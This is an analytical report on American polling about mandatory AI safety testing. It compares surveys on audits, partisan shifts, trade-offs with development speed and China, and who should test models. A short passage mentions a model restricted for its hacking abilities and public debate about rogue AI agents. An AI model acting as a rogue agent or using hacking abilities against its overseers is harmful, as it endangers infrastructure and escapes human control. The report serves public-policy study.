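Republican support rose by about twice the margin of error for the change on both proposals. Democratic support fell by more than the margin on testing, but not on audits. The drop among independents looks just as large, but the polls included too few of them to be sure. These margins treat opt-in panels as random samples, which understates the uncertainty. If the design effects were as large as the 1.85 implied by AIPI's 2026 poll, the margins on the Republican and Democratic shifts over testing would grow to just over 5 points, and both shifts would still exceed them.

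The steady overall figure is limited evidence that public opinion was stable. Support was already about 80%, which left little room for it to rise. The briefing may also have hidden some change. If news about AI had persuaded people between 2024 and 2025 that the technology was risky, an ordinary poll would have shown it, but the Maryland respondents of 2024 had already read about many of the same risks before answering. The surveys show that support held steady among people who had been briefed, but it could have risen over the same period among people who had not.

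### Why Republicans and Democrats moved

Changes in the sample may explain part of the shift. In 2024 the program interviewed registered voters, and in 2025 it interviewed all adults, including unregistered people, who tend to follow politics less closely. It also drew respondents from different panels. The share who had heard "a lot" or "some" about recent developments in AI fell from 75% to 69%, which is very unlikely to be true of the country as a whole. It fell from 79% to 71% among Democrats and from 74% to 53% among independents, and was almost unchanged among Republicans.

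The change from polling registered voters to polling all adults could account for the fall in support among Democrats. If one in five of the Democrats interviewed in 2025 was not registered, and registered Democrats still supported testing at 88%, then 53% support among unregistered Democrats would bring the total down to 81%. Support of 53% would be low, but it is possible.

The Republican rise is harder to explain this way. If support among registered Republicans had stayed at 76%, the total could reach 84% only if unregistered people made up at least a third of the Republican sample and all of that third favoured testing. Something else must have changed, whether Republicans' opinions or the kind of Republican the new panels supplied.

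One possible explanation is that the presidency passed from Joe Biden to Donald Trump between the two surveys. People may be more willing to let the government inspect companies when their own party runs it. However, the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* notes that the White House had just released an action plan that recommended against regulating AI, so Republicans were not simply following their leaders.

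Republicans' answers to the program's other questions fit this explanation fairly well. Their support for making companies tell the government how they had trained their AI also rose 10 points, from 67% to 77%. All three proposals on which their support changed would give federal officials power to examine companies' systems. Republican support stayed at 83% on two proposals about deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), which mainly restrict what people may publish. If the new panels had simply included more Republicans who agreed with everything, support on deepfakes should have risen too.

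The explanation works less well for Democrats. Their support also fell for the deepfake proposals, from 85% to 81% for mandatory labels and from 86% to 78% for a ban in campaign advertisements, so distrust of Trump's officials cannot be the only cause. Republicans were no less likely than before to be convinced by the argument that federal bureaucrats would build their own biases into the tests. Support for testing in the most Republican areas fell from 79% to 74%, when one would expect a rise, but this comparison is inconclusive because the program sorted areas into six groups in 2024 and four in 2025.

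The partisan gap of 2024 does seem to have closed by 2025. Democrats had been 12 points more supportive of testing than Republicans, and a year and a half later they were 3 points less supportive. The 3-point difference is within sampling error, so Republicans had not clearly overtaken them.

### AIPI's figures on mandatory standards

AIPI reported support for mandatory safety standards of 80% in June 2024, 73% in January 2025 and 78% in June 2026. The three questions described different policies, so these figures don't reliably show that support dipped around Trump's inauguration and recovered as models became more dangerous.

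The June 2024 result comes from *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation*, an AI Policy Institute press release about a poll of 1,481 voters. The release describes four approaches to AI, ranging from pausing the technology to letting companies develop it freely. The approach that 80% preferred would require safety measures and allow a new model's release only after a government oversight board had certified that the company had accounted for extreme risks. The release says that voters had to choose between the approaches, but it also reports that 24% preferred self-regulation. Because 80% and 24% add up to 104%, they cannot both come from a question that allowed each person only one answer.

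In January 2025, AIPI polled 1,228 people for *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*, an article in Transformer, which covers AI policy. This time AIPI presented the options in pairs. Respondents preferred mandatory standards, again with certification by a government board, to no regulation by 73% to 7%. In June 2026, AIPI repeated the pairing with likely voters but removed the board. Companies would have to build guardrails into their models but would not need approval to release them. Respondents preferred this version to no regulation by 78% to 8%.

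The January 2025 and June 2026 polls have four questions similar enough to compare. The AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Toplines* (2025) gives the full wording of the earlier versions. The last row concerns the federal office that tests models, called the AI Safety Institute in 2025 and now CAISI.

| Option chosen or supported | January 2025: for–against–unsure | June 2026: for–against–unsure | Support among those who took a side |
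|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards over no regulation | 73–7–20 | 78–8–14 | 91% → 91% |
| Mandatory standards over a temporary ban | 58–20–22 | 66–21–13 | 74% → 76% |
| Temporary ban over no regulation | 48–18–34 | 63–17–19 | 73% → 79% |
| Put the federal testing office into law | 56–12–32 | 64–17–20 | 82% → 79% |

Support rose in every row, but so did the share of respondents with an opinion. Excluding those who were unsure, 91% preferred mandatory standards to no regulation in both polls. Likely voters may have firmer opinions about policy than the broader 2025 sample, or people may have made up their minds in the 17 months between polls. AIPI changed both the population and the wording, so its figures don't show which explanation is right. Underlying support could even have fallen, if dropping the government board made the later version easier to accept.

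The question that offered a choice between a ban and no regulation comes closest to an exact repeat. Neither version mentioned a board, and AIPI made only small edits, such as changing "larger than" today's systems to "more powerful than" today's systems. Support for the ban rose by 15 points, far more than the 5.5 points that sampling error could explain. Even among respondents who took a side, support rose by 6 points, slightly more than would be expected from chance.

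The questions that came before it may have contributed to the change, though. In June 2026, respondents had already answered a series of questions about bioweapons, losing control of AI and a guaranteed off switch. In January 2025, the earlier questions were mainly about China, exports and cybersecurity. The result is weak evidence of growing reluctance to leave AI unregulated, and it doesn't show whether people prefer testing to other kinds of regulation.

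### Opinion during the AI incidents of 2026

Events in 2026 gave people reasons to want more testing. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos in April because of its hacking abilities, and by September there was public debate about rogue AI agents. No pollster asked the same question about mandatory testing both before and after these events, so there is no direct measure of whether they increased support.

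The share of adults who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). In late September 2026 it was 53%, which the poll described as little changed. The big increase in pessimism therefore came before Mythos and the summer's warnings about agents, and opinion stayed level through them. This is the nearest thing to a test of whether those events changed opinion, but it is not very sensitive, since someone could be alarmed by a model that hacks infrastructure and still find AI useful for writing emails.

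Views on regulation have moved even less. In the same two Quinnipiac surveys of April 2025 and March 2026, the share saying the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% to 74%, or from 82% to 85% excluding those with no opinion. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's panel, the share who thought the government had done too little rose from 65% to 68% between early spring and summer 2026, a change within sampling error. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* also reports a majority for stricter AI rules in its March 2025 survey and similar results in a later one.

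Pessimism about AI and support for regulating it may not rise together. In Gallup (2026), a yearly survey with Bentley University, the share of people aged 18 to 29 who thought AI did more harm than good went from 30% in 2023 to 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. On regulation, Monmouth found in 2023 that 76% of adults under 35 favoured an FDA-like agency, against just under half of older adults. In the 2025 Maryland survey, 84% of under-35s favoured testing, the highest share of any age group, compared with 69% of those aged 55 to 64. In 2026, AIPI found that voters under 35 were the least supportive of its testing bill. Each poll asked a different question, so these results can't show whether young people's support for regulation rose or fell as they became more pessimistic about AI.

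The most striking figures from late 2026 each come from a single survey, with no earlier results for comparison. Labow reports that 64% of adults, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, thought in September that AI was developing too quickly. Quinnipiac found that 86% supported independent safety standards. Both pollsters use random samples of all adults, so repeating these questions in the same words could show whether public opinion changes after the next incident.

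## Support when testing would slow development or help China

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% of adults supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Claims Journal called the standards "benchmarks", which suggests a test with a pass mark. Quinnipiac's word, "standards", is broader and could also cover how a company guards its systems or reports accidents.

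This was a trade-off question, which asks whether people would still want something if they had to give up something else to get it. Few people would turn down safety that had no drawbacks, so the claim that the public wants mandatory testing needs support from questions like this. Pollsters have written them in three ways. Some state a drawback as part of the proposal, as Quinnipiac did. Some ask people to choose between safety and a rival goal, such as staying ahead of China. Others present the opponents' arguments before asking for an answer.

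### Slower development

*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, describes a Gallup survey from spring 2025. It asked adults whether the government should prioritize maintaining rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI then developed more slowly, or developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant reducing the rules. Eighty percent chose maintaining the rules, including 79% of Republicans and 88% of Democrats, while 9% chose faster development and 11% were unsure. Gallup's partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, is concerned with staying ahead of China, so it had no obvious reason to hope for this result.

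However, Gallup did not ask which rules people wanted to keep, and "maintain" suggests existing rules. No federal statute required companies to test their models in 2025, so respondents could have favored keeping the rules while opposing a new testing requirement. Others may have been thinking mainly of data security. In the same survey, 72% thought that independent experts should run safety tests before release, but that question did not mention any drawback to testing.

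A more general problem with presenting slower development as a drawback is that many Americans want it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% of adults in a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC) thought AI was developing too fast, while only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. For someone who already wants AI to slow down, the words "even if it slows down AI development" are another reason to say yes.

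When Quinnipiac asked the same people about the pace of AI development, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Together they make up 77% of adults, so as many as 77 of the 86 points of support for safety standards could have come from people for whom a slowdown was no sacrifice. At least 9 points must have come from the other 23%, which means at least 39% of the people who had not asked for a slowdown were willing to accept one. The true share could be much higher, and a cross-tabulation of the two questions would show it.

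In the poll behind CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), also from September, Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. They were optimistic about scientific advances and worried about jobs. A year earlier, however, just under two-thirds of adults polled by the Future of Life Institute (2025) supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers had proved it safe. Nearly three quarters favoured "slow, heavily regulated" development, but this result does not clarify the trade-off because the option combined pace and regulation. Some people may have chosen it for the regulation and others for the slower pace.

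People who like AI have more to lose from a slowdown, so their answers are more informative. In Gallup's survey, about three quarters of the adults who trusted AI to make fair decisions chose the safety rules over speed. Trust was more common among those who chose speed (56%) than among those who chose the rules (30%), but hardly anyone chose speed. Since 80% of adults chose the rules, those who chose them and trusted AI were 24% of all adults (30% of 80%), out of the 31% who trusted AI.

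Frequent users seem to agree. *Proceed with Caution* (Whittaker, 2026) reports a July 2026 survey of 1,000 registered voters by the centrist think tank Third Way and the polling firm GBAO. Among people who used AI every day, 55% viewed it favourably, compared with 31% of all voters. Yet only 3% of daily users thought AI needed no regulation, a slightly smaller share than among people who never used it. Third Way did not tell them that regulation would slow improvements to their tools, so this is weaker evidence than Gallup's.

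Quinnipiac found 86% support with a question that warned of delay, which is similar to the support in two polls without that warning. Third Way found 84% support for safety standards for the most powerful models, and Verasight found 89% for independent review before deployment. This suggests that the warning did not put many people off, but the comparison is rough because the questions and samples differ. None of the three pollsters measured the warning's effect directly by giving it to a random half of respondents.

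### Staying ahead of China

President Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, have argued that regulation could make the United States lose its technological lead, according to Change Research. Technology executives and lobbyists have made the same argument for years.

In Gallup's survey, 79% of Americans called it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Twenty-two percent thought the country was falling behind, and 12% thought it was moving ahead. Quinnipiac found in September 2026 that 69% considered it important to stay ahead of China and that 81% put safety before innovation.

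Many people must therefore hold both views. In Gallup's survey, 80% chose the safety rules and 79% wanted to be ahead, so at least 59% (80 + 79 − 100) wanted both. The same calculation gives at least 50% for Quinnipiac's survey. But neither pollster asked respondents to weigh safety against the race with China, so the results don't show how much of one goal people would give up for the other. Claims Journal also noted that it was unclear how Quinnipiac's respondents ranked the two.

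Competition with China ranks low when people compare it with other concerns. Whittaker reports that Third Way gave voters a list of worries that included online predators, the cost of living and misuse of personal data, and the prospect of China overtaking the United States as the dominant economic power came last. In the AP-NORC survey, slightly less than half of adults rated competing with China as highly important for the government, while about eight in ten said the same of keeping AI under human control. These rankings suggest that people would favor safety if asked to choose between it and competing with China, and a few pollsters have asked them to choose.

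In June 2024, AIPI asked 1,040 people to choose between "a careful controlled approach" to AI and moving as fast as possible "to be the first country to get extremely powerful AI". TIME reported that 75% of both Democrats and Republicans chose the careful approach. But AIPI had described that approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so a voter worried about China could have chosen it for that reason.

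Support was much lower on a second question in the same poll, which made the race more explicit. Half of voters wanted the United States to use its lead to stop powerful AI from emerging anywhere, through "safety restrictions and aggressive testing requirements". Another 23% wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible and gain a decisive advantage over China. The remaining 27% chose neither. The first option mentions testing but goes much further than a domestic testing law, because the United States would also have to restrain other countries.

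In December 2025, Fox News asked a simpler question of 1,001 registered voters, who were drawn at random from a national voter file and mostly reached by telephone. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 80% favoured careful development to manage risks to the country and 20% favoured rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Of all the polls on China, this one has the best sample and the plainest choice, and Fox has no stake in a testing bill. But it asked about the pace of development rather than mandatory testing, and someone who wants companies to be careful may trust them to do that without a law.

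In May 2026 Fox asked about innovation instead of China and got almost the same result. When asked what AI regulation should prioritise, 80% of voters chose protecting the public interest and 19% chose promoting innovation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). But the age pattern reversed. In December, voters under 30 had been more likely than those aged 65 and over to choose care. In May, 66% of the under-30s chose the public interest, compared with 88% of the oldest group. Older voters may care more about the race with China, and younger voters more about innovation. That would also fit AIPI's finding that voters under 35 were the least supportive of a testing bill after hearing that it would slow innovation.

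In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) asked voters which of two priorities the government should have. One, labelled "AI opportunity", was to avoid new review requirements and help American companies develop AI quickly. The other was to review advanced models for serious risks before release. Voters preferred safety review by 69% to 19%, with support from 74% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans. AIPI's introduction mentioned the aim of staying ahead of foreign competitors, but the options were uneven. The description of safety review listed cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks and threats to critical infrastructure, while the description of AI opportunity didn't include anything the country would lose by going slower.

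The table shows these results alongside the ones on speed. The last column again leaves out people who were unsure or chose neither option.

| Poll | Safety side | Other side | Result | Safety share among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, spring 2025 | Keep safety rules, even if slower | Develop quickly, even with fewer rules | 80–9 | 90% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Require independent standards, even if slower | Oppose | 86–9 | 91% |
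| Fox News, May 2026 | Protect the public interest | Promote innovation | 80–19 | 81% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Develop carefully | Stay ahead of countries like China | 80–20 | 80% |
| AIPI, June 2026 | Review models before release | Focus on AI opportunity | 69–19 | 78% |
| AIPI, June 2026 | Review models before release | Light-touch oversight | 68–20 | 77% |
| AIPI, June 2024 | Use the US lead to restrain all countries | Outpace China | 50–23 | 68% |
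| AIPI, June 2026 | Share safety standards with other countries | Oppose | 55–26 | 68% |

Gallup and Fox both reported 80%, but their results differ by about 10 points when unsure respondents are excluded. Support seems to be somewhat lower when the alternative is a goal people value than when it is only faster development. The size of the drop is uncertain because the polls also differ in population, date and policy.

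The two lowest results probably reflect the proposals' international controls more than the mention of China. Both proposals involved controls that reached beyond the United States, and Americans are divided about those even when nobody mentions China. In Fox's May survey, 51% wanted to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49% wanted to act independently. AIPI did mention China in both cases, and in the 2026 question it told voters that "adversaries like China" might continue without restrictions. But Fox's December question also mentioned China, without proposing any international controls, and 80% still chose care.

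Change Research asked the most direct version of the question in April 2026, when a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter AI rules even if they might hand the lead to China. A year earlier, it had asked 2,299 voters about rules that would make American companies less competitive globally, and majorities in every party favoured them. Republicans were less united in 2026. More of them supported regulation than opposed it, but their support was clearly lower than other voters'. The majority in the 2025 survey also supported maintaining America's lead and slowing China's AI development, but most ranked the race below regulation.

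Some respondents may not have seen a conflict between testing and competing with China. In AIPI's June 2026 survey, 71% of voters said it was more important for AI policy to keep powerful AI away from America's enemies and maintain the country's strategic advantage, while 17% chose giving developers the freedom to innovate. Industry lobbyists treat strategic advantage and freedom for developers as one cause, but most voters were willing to choose between them. Fear of China can even lead people to support testing, if they think an unsafe or poorly guarded model would end up in Chinese hands.

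### Hearing the arguments against regulation

Survey respondents can easily skim past a phrase such as "even if it slows down development." The University of Maryland surveys made respondents spend time on the opposing case by having them rate five arguments for testing and five against. The proposal covered AI that makes decisions such as approving loans, so the ratings apply only indirectly to frontier models. The table gives the 2025 ratings from the Program for Public Consultation's questionnaire.

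| Argument | Convincing | Very convincing |
|---|---|---|
| **For testing** | | |
| Caution is worth some lost innovation, because companies cut corners | 84% | 40% |
| AI errors have already done widespread harm | 84% | 47% |
| Government should prevent mass harm, as it does with drugs | 83% | 39% |
| Companies use AI to exploit their customers | 82% | 45% |
| AI programs treat some groups worse than others | 77% | 33% |
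| **Against testing** | | |
| Officials would gain too much power and insert their own bias | 69% | 25% |
| Industry can test faster and has already promised to | 64% | 22% |
| Existing law already makes companies liable | 62% | 20% |
| Testing would raise prices, hurt innovation and lose benefits | 60% | 20% |
| The market will solve the problem | 59% | 19% |

Each argument against testing was convincing to a majority of respondents, but 79% still favoured the proposal. Respondents answered soon after reading the last and most persuasive objection, which was about officials' power.

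If 60% of adults found the argument about costs convincing and 79% favoured testing, then at least 39% of adults, or about half of the supporters, did both. They had read that testing would raise prices and hurt innovation, thought the argument had some force, and still supported testing. In the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the program's director, Steven Kull, similarly interprets the results as showing that the public is wary of government regulation but warier of unconstrained AI.

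However, two thirds of those who found the cost argument convincing called it only somewhat convincing. Some people also rate every argument highly. Republicans found all five opposing arguments more convincing than Democrats did, yet they were at least as supportive of testing. Independents gave nearly every argument on both sides lower ratings than either party did. The gap between the ratings for the two sides is therefore more informative than the level of either. On average, 41% found an argument for testing very convincing, compared with 21% for an argument against it.

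Some supporters were also reluctant. On the survey's 0-to-10 scale of acceptability, where 5 meant "just tolerable", 70% of respondents rated the proposal above 5, so at least 9 of the 79 percentage points of support came from people who found it just tolerable at best.

None of the five objections mentioned China. The survey's closest comparison was a separate proposal for a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which select and fire on targets without human control. Respondents read that such limits could give an advantage to enemies who ignored them. Majorities of 60% to 64% found the arguments against the treaty convincing, but 74% still favoured it. People may feel differently about these weapons than about delays to AI releases, so this is only weak evidence of how the China argument would affect support for testing.

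AIPI's shorter arguments did not overturn majorities either. In June 2026, it told voters that a formal safety review could create red tape, slow innovation and give officials too much control, and 65% supported the review while 19% opposed it. It also proposed requiring AI companies to protect their models against theft by foreign governments. Voters supported this by 70% to 14% after hearing that it could mean "costly compliance requirements" and slower development. AIPI always presented the supporters' case as well, so these results don't show how much the critics' case alone would have lowered support.

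### Costs with a figure attached

An AI company could object that these drawbacks don't seem real to respondents. The questions don't specify how long development would be delayed or what would happen if the lead passed to China, while the dangers they describe are often specific. The company could argue that respondents who weigh a bioweapon against a vague delay will choose safety, but would reconsider if the delay meant waiting another year for a cancer drug.

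The objection is correct that none of the polls described here specified a price, a delay in months or a medical treatment that testing would hold back. The Maryland survey came closest. Respondents read in its briefing that people widely expect AI to help create life-saving drugs, detect tumours earlier and reduce deaths on the road, and that experts expect it to add several trillion dollars to the world economy. They then read an argument that companies would pass the expense of testing on to consumers and that "we could lose out on many possible benefits of AI". The argument did not specify how much consumers would pay or which benefits they would lose.

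The prospect of slower medical progress could weaken support for mandatory testing, because people expect AI to contribute a great deal to medicine. In Third Way's survey, 81% of voters thought it likely that AI would speed up medical research and lead to breakthroughs. Whittaker concludes that voters will accept some loss of speed and innovation for stronger protection but don't want to give up all of AI's benefits. However, Third Way didn't ask voters whether they would give up a particular breakthrough, so it is unclear how much they would sacrifice.

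Support might not fall if poll questions specified the delay or price increase that testing would cause, because people may imagine a larger one when the question is vague. A respondent who hears "slower development" could be picturing years, while the executive order of June 2026 gives the government up to 30 days with a model before release. Similarly, if testing a model cost its developer $100 million and the company passed the full amount on to 50 million subscribers, each would pay an extra $2.

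A pollster could measure how much delay the public would accept by randomly assigning respondents to four groups. One group would be told that a required safety test would delay each new model by a month, another six months and another two years, while the fourth would be told nothing about delay. If the questions were otherwise identical, any difference between the groups beyond chance would be the effect of the delay. If support held up at a month but collapsed at two years, the public would be endorsing something like the present review window but not a long approval process. If support barely changed, either people would care very little about speed or they would not be paying attention to the number. The pollster could check which by asking respondents at the end how long the delay was.

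Such an experiment needs a large sample. With 2,000 respondents in four groups of 500, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is, at its widest:

1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 500) ≈ 6.2 points

With a design effect of 1.5, about the same as in Quinnipiac's poll, it grows to 7.6 points. The survey could detect a fall from 80% to 70% but would probably miss a fall to 75%.

A question about medicine would need more care, because a law on frontier models might not cover the software that a hospital uses to find tumours. A pollster who told people that testing would delay cancer diagnosis could be describing an effect that the law would not have. The pollster would also have to be as specific about the harm that testing might prevent, or the question would bias answers against testing. Respondents would not have to wait for a drug or pay a higher price, so their answers would be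 a better guide to how quickly support falls as the delay or price increases than to what they would accept in practice.

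## Who should do the testing: government, independent experts or companies

In Gallup's spring 2025 survey, 72% of American adults said independent experts should test AI systems for safety before release. Far fewer wanted the government (48%) or each company (37%) to do it, according to Vigers and Lall. The result is fair evidence of public support for independent testing, but it doesn't show what respondents thought would make an expert independent.

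### What "independent" can mean

A tester's independence depends on who picks the tester, who pays, who sees the results and who can act on them.

A company that picks its own auditor can avoid the strict ones. If it also pays the auditor, an auditor who wants the contract again next year has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks for leniency. A regulator could instead assign auditors from a list and still bill the company, so auditors would gain nothing by being lenient.

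Even an honest audit may achieve little if only the company sees the report, because the company might keep an alarming result secret. Publishing the report protects people only if the company, a regulator or a court then acts on it.

Suppose two auditors examine the same model. Neither works for the developer, so both are independent in the usual sense. The developer chooses and pays the first, who signs a confidentiality agreement and reports to the developer's board. A regulator assigns the second, pays her from a levy on AI companies, publishes her findings and can stop the release. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors by 31 December, and those auditors, like the first, will get the job from the company.

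A tester may also need independence from politicians. A federal laboratory doesn't depend on AI companies for business, but it answers to an administration. In an interview with the Boston public broadcaster GBH, Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, which advocates AI safety laws, called for technical experts independent of both AI companies and political pressure. He also wanted a government official to be able to review the experts' judgements and block unsafe behaviour, a power he said no state bill contained.

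Gallup's respondents could have pictured any of these arrangements, though many may have been thinking of academics. When the Future of Life Institute asked adults in autumn 2025 whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety, respondents named sources including university researchers, international bodies and researchers at non-profits, while one in five trusted nobody (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). A commercial auditor hired by the developer would be very different from the sources they named.

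### Why Gallup's figures are not a ranking

Gallup's three shares add up to 157%, so respondents could evidently name more than one tester. Many did. The smallest number who could have done so comes from assuming that everyone named either one tester or all three. If x is the percentage who named all three, then

(100 − x) + 3x = 157, so x = 28.5

At least about 28% therefore wanted more than one kind of tester. The share would be 57% if everybody named at least one and nobody named all three.

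Gallup's figures show how many people find each tester acceptable, not which one they prefer, so the 24-point lead for experts over government does not establish that more people prefer experts. At least 20% of adults (72 + 48 − 100) named both, and possibly all 48% who named the government also named experts. If they did, and if each of them would have put the government first when allowed only one answer, the same respondents would have split 48% for the government, 28% for companies and 24% for experts. Nothing suggests that opinion really looks like this, but the figures are consistent with it.

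The survey also asked who should write the rules: 54% named the government and 53% named companies working together. Only 16% would let each company write its own. Since 37% would let each company run tests, at least 21% of adults would let a company test its own systems but not write its own rules. These respondents might accept tests run by the company as long as someone else decided what counts as a pass.

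Another survey suggests a similar preference for shared control. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked 2,000 adults in March and April 2025 to choose the one option they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The most popular answer was "none of the above". The researchers treat this answer as having no opinion, though some respondents may have meant that they trusted nobody on the list. Among those who chose one of the listed options, more than half picked a multinational or a public-private partnership over the US government or private firms.

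Respondents to the Future of Life Institute's survey overall ranked international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations above technology companies as the bodies that should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. The 15% of adults who knew least about what AI can already do put the companies first. Neither survey asked about testing, which is a much smaller job than running a model or deciding whether to build it.

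### Government against companies

Most polls that force a choice don't offer independent experts as an option. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked voters whether companies should write their own safety standards and judge whether they were meeting them, or whether the federal government should set standards for the most advanced models and evaluate the companies against them. Voters preferred the government by 62% to 24%, with majorities among Democrats (67%), Republicans (61%) and independents (57%). Voters who wanted the government to write the standards and independent experts to check them had no matching option, and probably chose the government as the closer one.

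Three other pollsters have asked similar questions. Verasight asked who should generally have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree about safety. MassINC Polling Group's *Anthropic AI Survey* (2026) asked Massachusetts voters whether companies should ensure the safety of their own models "without government interference" or whether the government should oversee companies whose models create serious risks. Fox News asked in December 2025 who should oversee AI.

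| Poll | Government | Companies | Unsure or neither | Government, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 62% | 24% | 14% | 72% |
| MassINC Polling Group, June–July 2026 (Massachusetts) | 59% | 23% | 18% | 72% |
| Verasight, June 2026 | 49% | 15% | 35% | 77% |
| Fox News, December 2025 (three options added together) | 61% | 28% | about 10% | 69% |

Among respondents who took a side, the share who chose the government varied only from 69% to 77% across four questions with very different wording.

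In the Fox poll, voters preferred government oversight to the industry overseeing itself by 61% to 28%, almost the same as in AIPI's poll. The 61% combines the 26% who named state governments, the 24% who named Congress and the 11% who named the president. Because support for government was split three ways, the tech industry was the most common single answer. Balara reports the four answers separately and describes voters as divided, but they disagreed much more about which part of government should be in charge than about whether it should be government at all.

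In May 2026, Fox changed the format and had voters rate each possible regulator separately. According to Balara, 54% said the tech industry should have "a great deal" of responsibility for regulating AI, 51% said the same of the federal government and 39% of state governments. The industry's share nearly doubled, apparently mainly because voters could now choose it without rejecting the others. The word "responsibility" is also vague. Voters could give the industry responsibility and still want someone else to test its models, as most people would with a carmaker's brakes.

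In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey of February and March 2026, 52% of adults wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulating AI, 15% wanted the states to, and a third were unsure. But Massachusetts voters preferred, by 66% to 21%, that their state take a leading role rather than wait for Washington. The two results are compatible, because people who want a federal law may not be willing to wait for one. Half of the voters in AIPI's survey said states should be allowed to regulate AI until Congress passes legislation.

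### A permanent federal testing office

AIPI also asked about CAISI, the federal office that tests advanced models under voluntary agreements. Respondents read that CAISI exists only by executive action, so a future administration could weaken or eliminate it, and that some policymakers want to establish it in law. They also read that critics expect this to create unnecessary bureaucracy and give the government too much influence over the industry. In response, 64% supported establishing CAISI in law, 17% opposed it and 20% were unsure.

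Among Democrats, 67% supported giving CAISI a basis in law, compared with 56% who supported the testing it does now. Republican support was almost identical on the two questions, at 66% and 65%. Democrats may have preferred the proposal because it would make CAISI harder for a president to abolish. A basis in law would not by itself require any company to submit a model for testing.

The 11-point gap among Democrats is only slightly larger than the roughly 10 points that chance could plausibly produce between two separate groups of this size. The same people answered both questions, so the threshold is probably lower. But the wording also differed in other ways, and only the CAISI question included the argument that the office would help the United States lead on global standards. Independence from the White House is therefore a plausible but unproven reason for the gap.

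### The Massachusetts poll

In July 2026, while the Massachusetts Senate was considering an economic development bill with AI provisions, GBH reported that three quarters of the state's voters favoured regulations that would create a commission on AI. The commission would consider measures such as hiring third-party auditors to check that developers follow their safety protocols. The reported figure is for regulations creating the commission, though a reader could easily take it as support for outside audits.

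In a survey sponsored by Anthropic, MassINC Polling Group interviewed 1,264 registered voters by telephone, text message and online between 23 June and 1 July, with a margin of error of 3.7 points. Seventy-five percent of respondents supported requiring the largest AI companies to assess catastrophic risks, publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state attorney general, with penalties for noncompliance. The question did not mention a commission or an auditor.

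Nor did any of the nine measures the pollster tested. Two of them concerned checks on AI systems, and in both the company would do the checking. One would require big AI companies to examine regularly whether their systems could cause very serious harm, and the other would require them to check whether their safety steps were working. Each had the support of 85% of voters. GBH reported average support of 56% for the nine measures, but the published figures average about 86%. The 56% figure matches the share who strongly supported fines of up to $1 million, the least popular measure.

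When asked who should be mainly responsible for enforcing any rules, 39% of respondents chose a separate state agency or commission, 33% the attorney general and 13% the companies themselves. So 72% wanted a public body to enforce the rules, although under the rules as the survey described them, companies would examine their own models. The poll is good evidence that voters want someone with legal power to enforce the tests, but it can't show whether they would have preferred an outside tester, because MassINC didn't offer that option. Massachusetts is also a Democratic state (55% of the sample were Democrats or leaned that way), so the enforcement result may not hold for the whole country.

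### Trust in the possible overseers

The most detailed figures on trust come from Fathom, a non-profit that promotes private verification of AI systems and takes no money from corporations. It surveyed 2,036 people between 28 August and 4 September 2025 and asked how much they trusted various bodies to ensure that AI is developed with proper guardrails. Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) reports that 56% trusted independent subject experts, 50% technology companies and 42% federal agencies. Elected officials in Washington came last with 35%. The report's summary describes this last figure as trust in "the federal government", which understates trust in the agencies that would do the testing.

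Experts had a smaller lead among Republicans, of whom 56% trusted experts, 55% the companies and 50% federal agencies. Independents trusted all three less, and only a third trusted federal agencies.

Fathom asked again in early 2026. Its *AI Governance* reports higher trust in all the groups it asked about and describes the ranking, with experts first, as a strengthening trend. The third column below shows the 2025 figures recalculated without the people who answered "don't know".

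| Trusted to oversee AI | 2025 | 2025, without "don't know" | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent experts | 56% | 63% | 71% |
| Technology companies | 50% | 54% | 61% |
| Federal agencies | 42% | 46% | 51% |
| Elected officials | 35% | 39% | 37% |

If Fathom dropped the "don't know" option in 2026, that would account for about half of the rise in trust in experts. The sample may also have changed. In 2025, 48% of respondents used AI daily or weekly. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) reported that nearly two thirds used it at least weekly by early 2026, a very large increase in five months. Frequent users tend to view AI companies more favourably. By contrast, Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) found that trust in the technology itself was still low and largely unchanged since 2025. The evidence for the order of the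 four groups is stronger than the evidence for the rise in trust.

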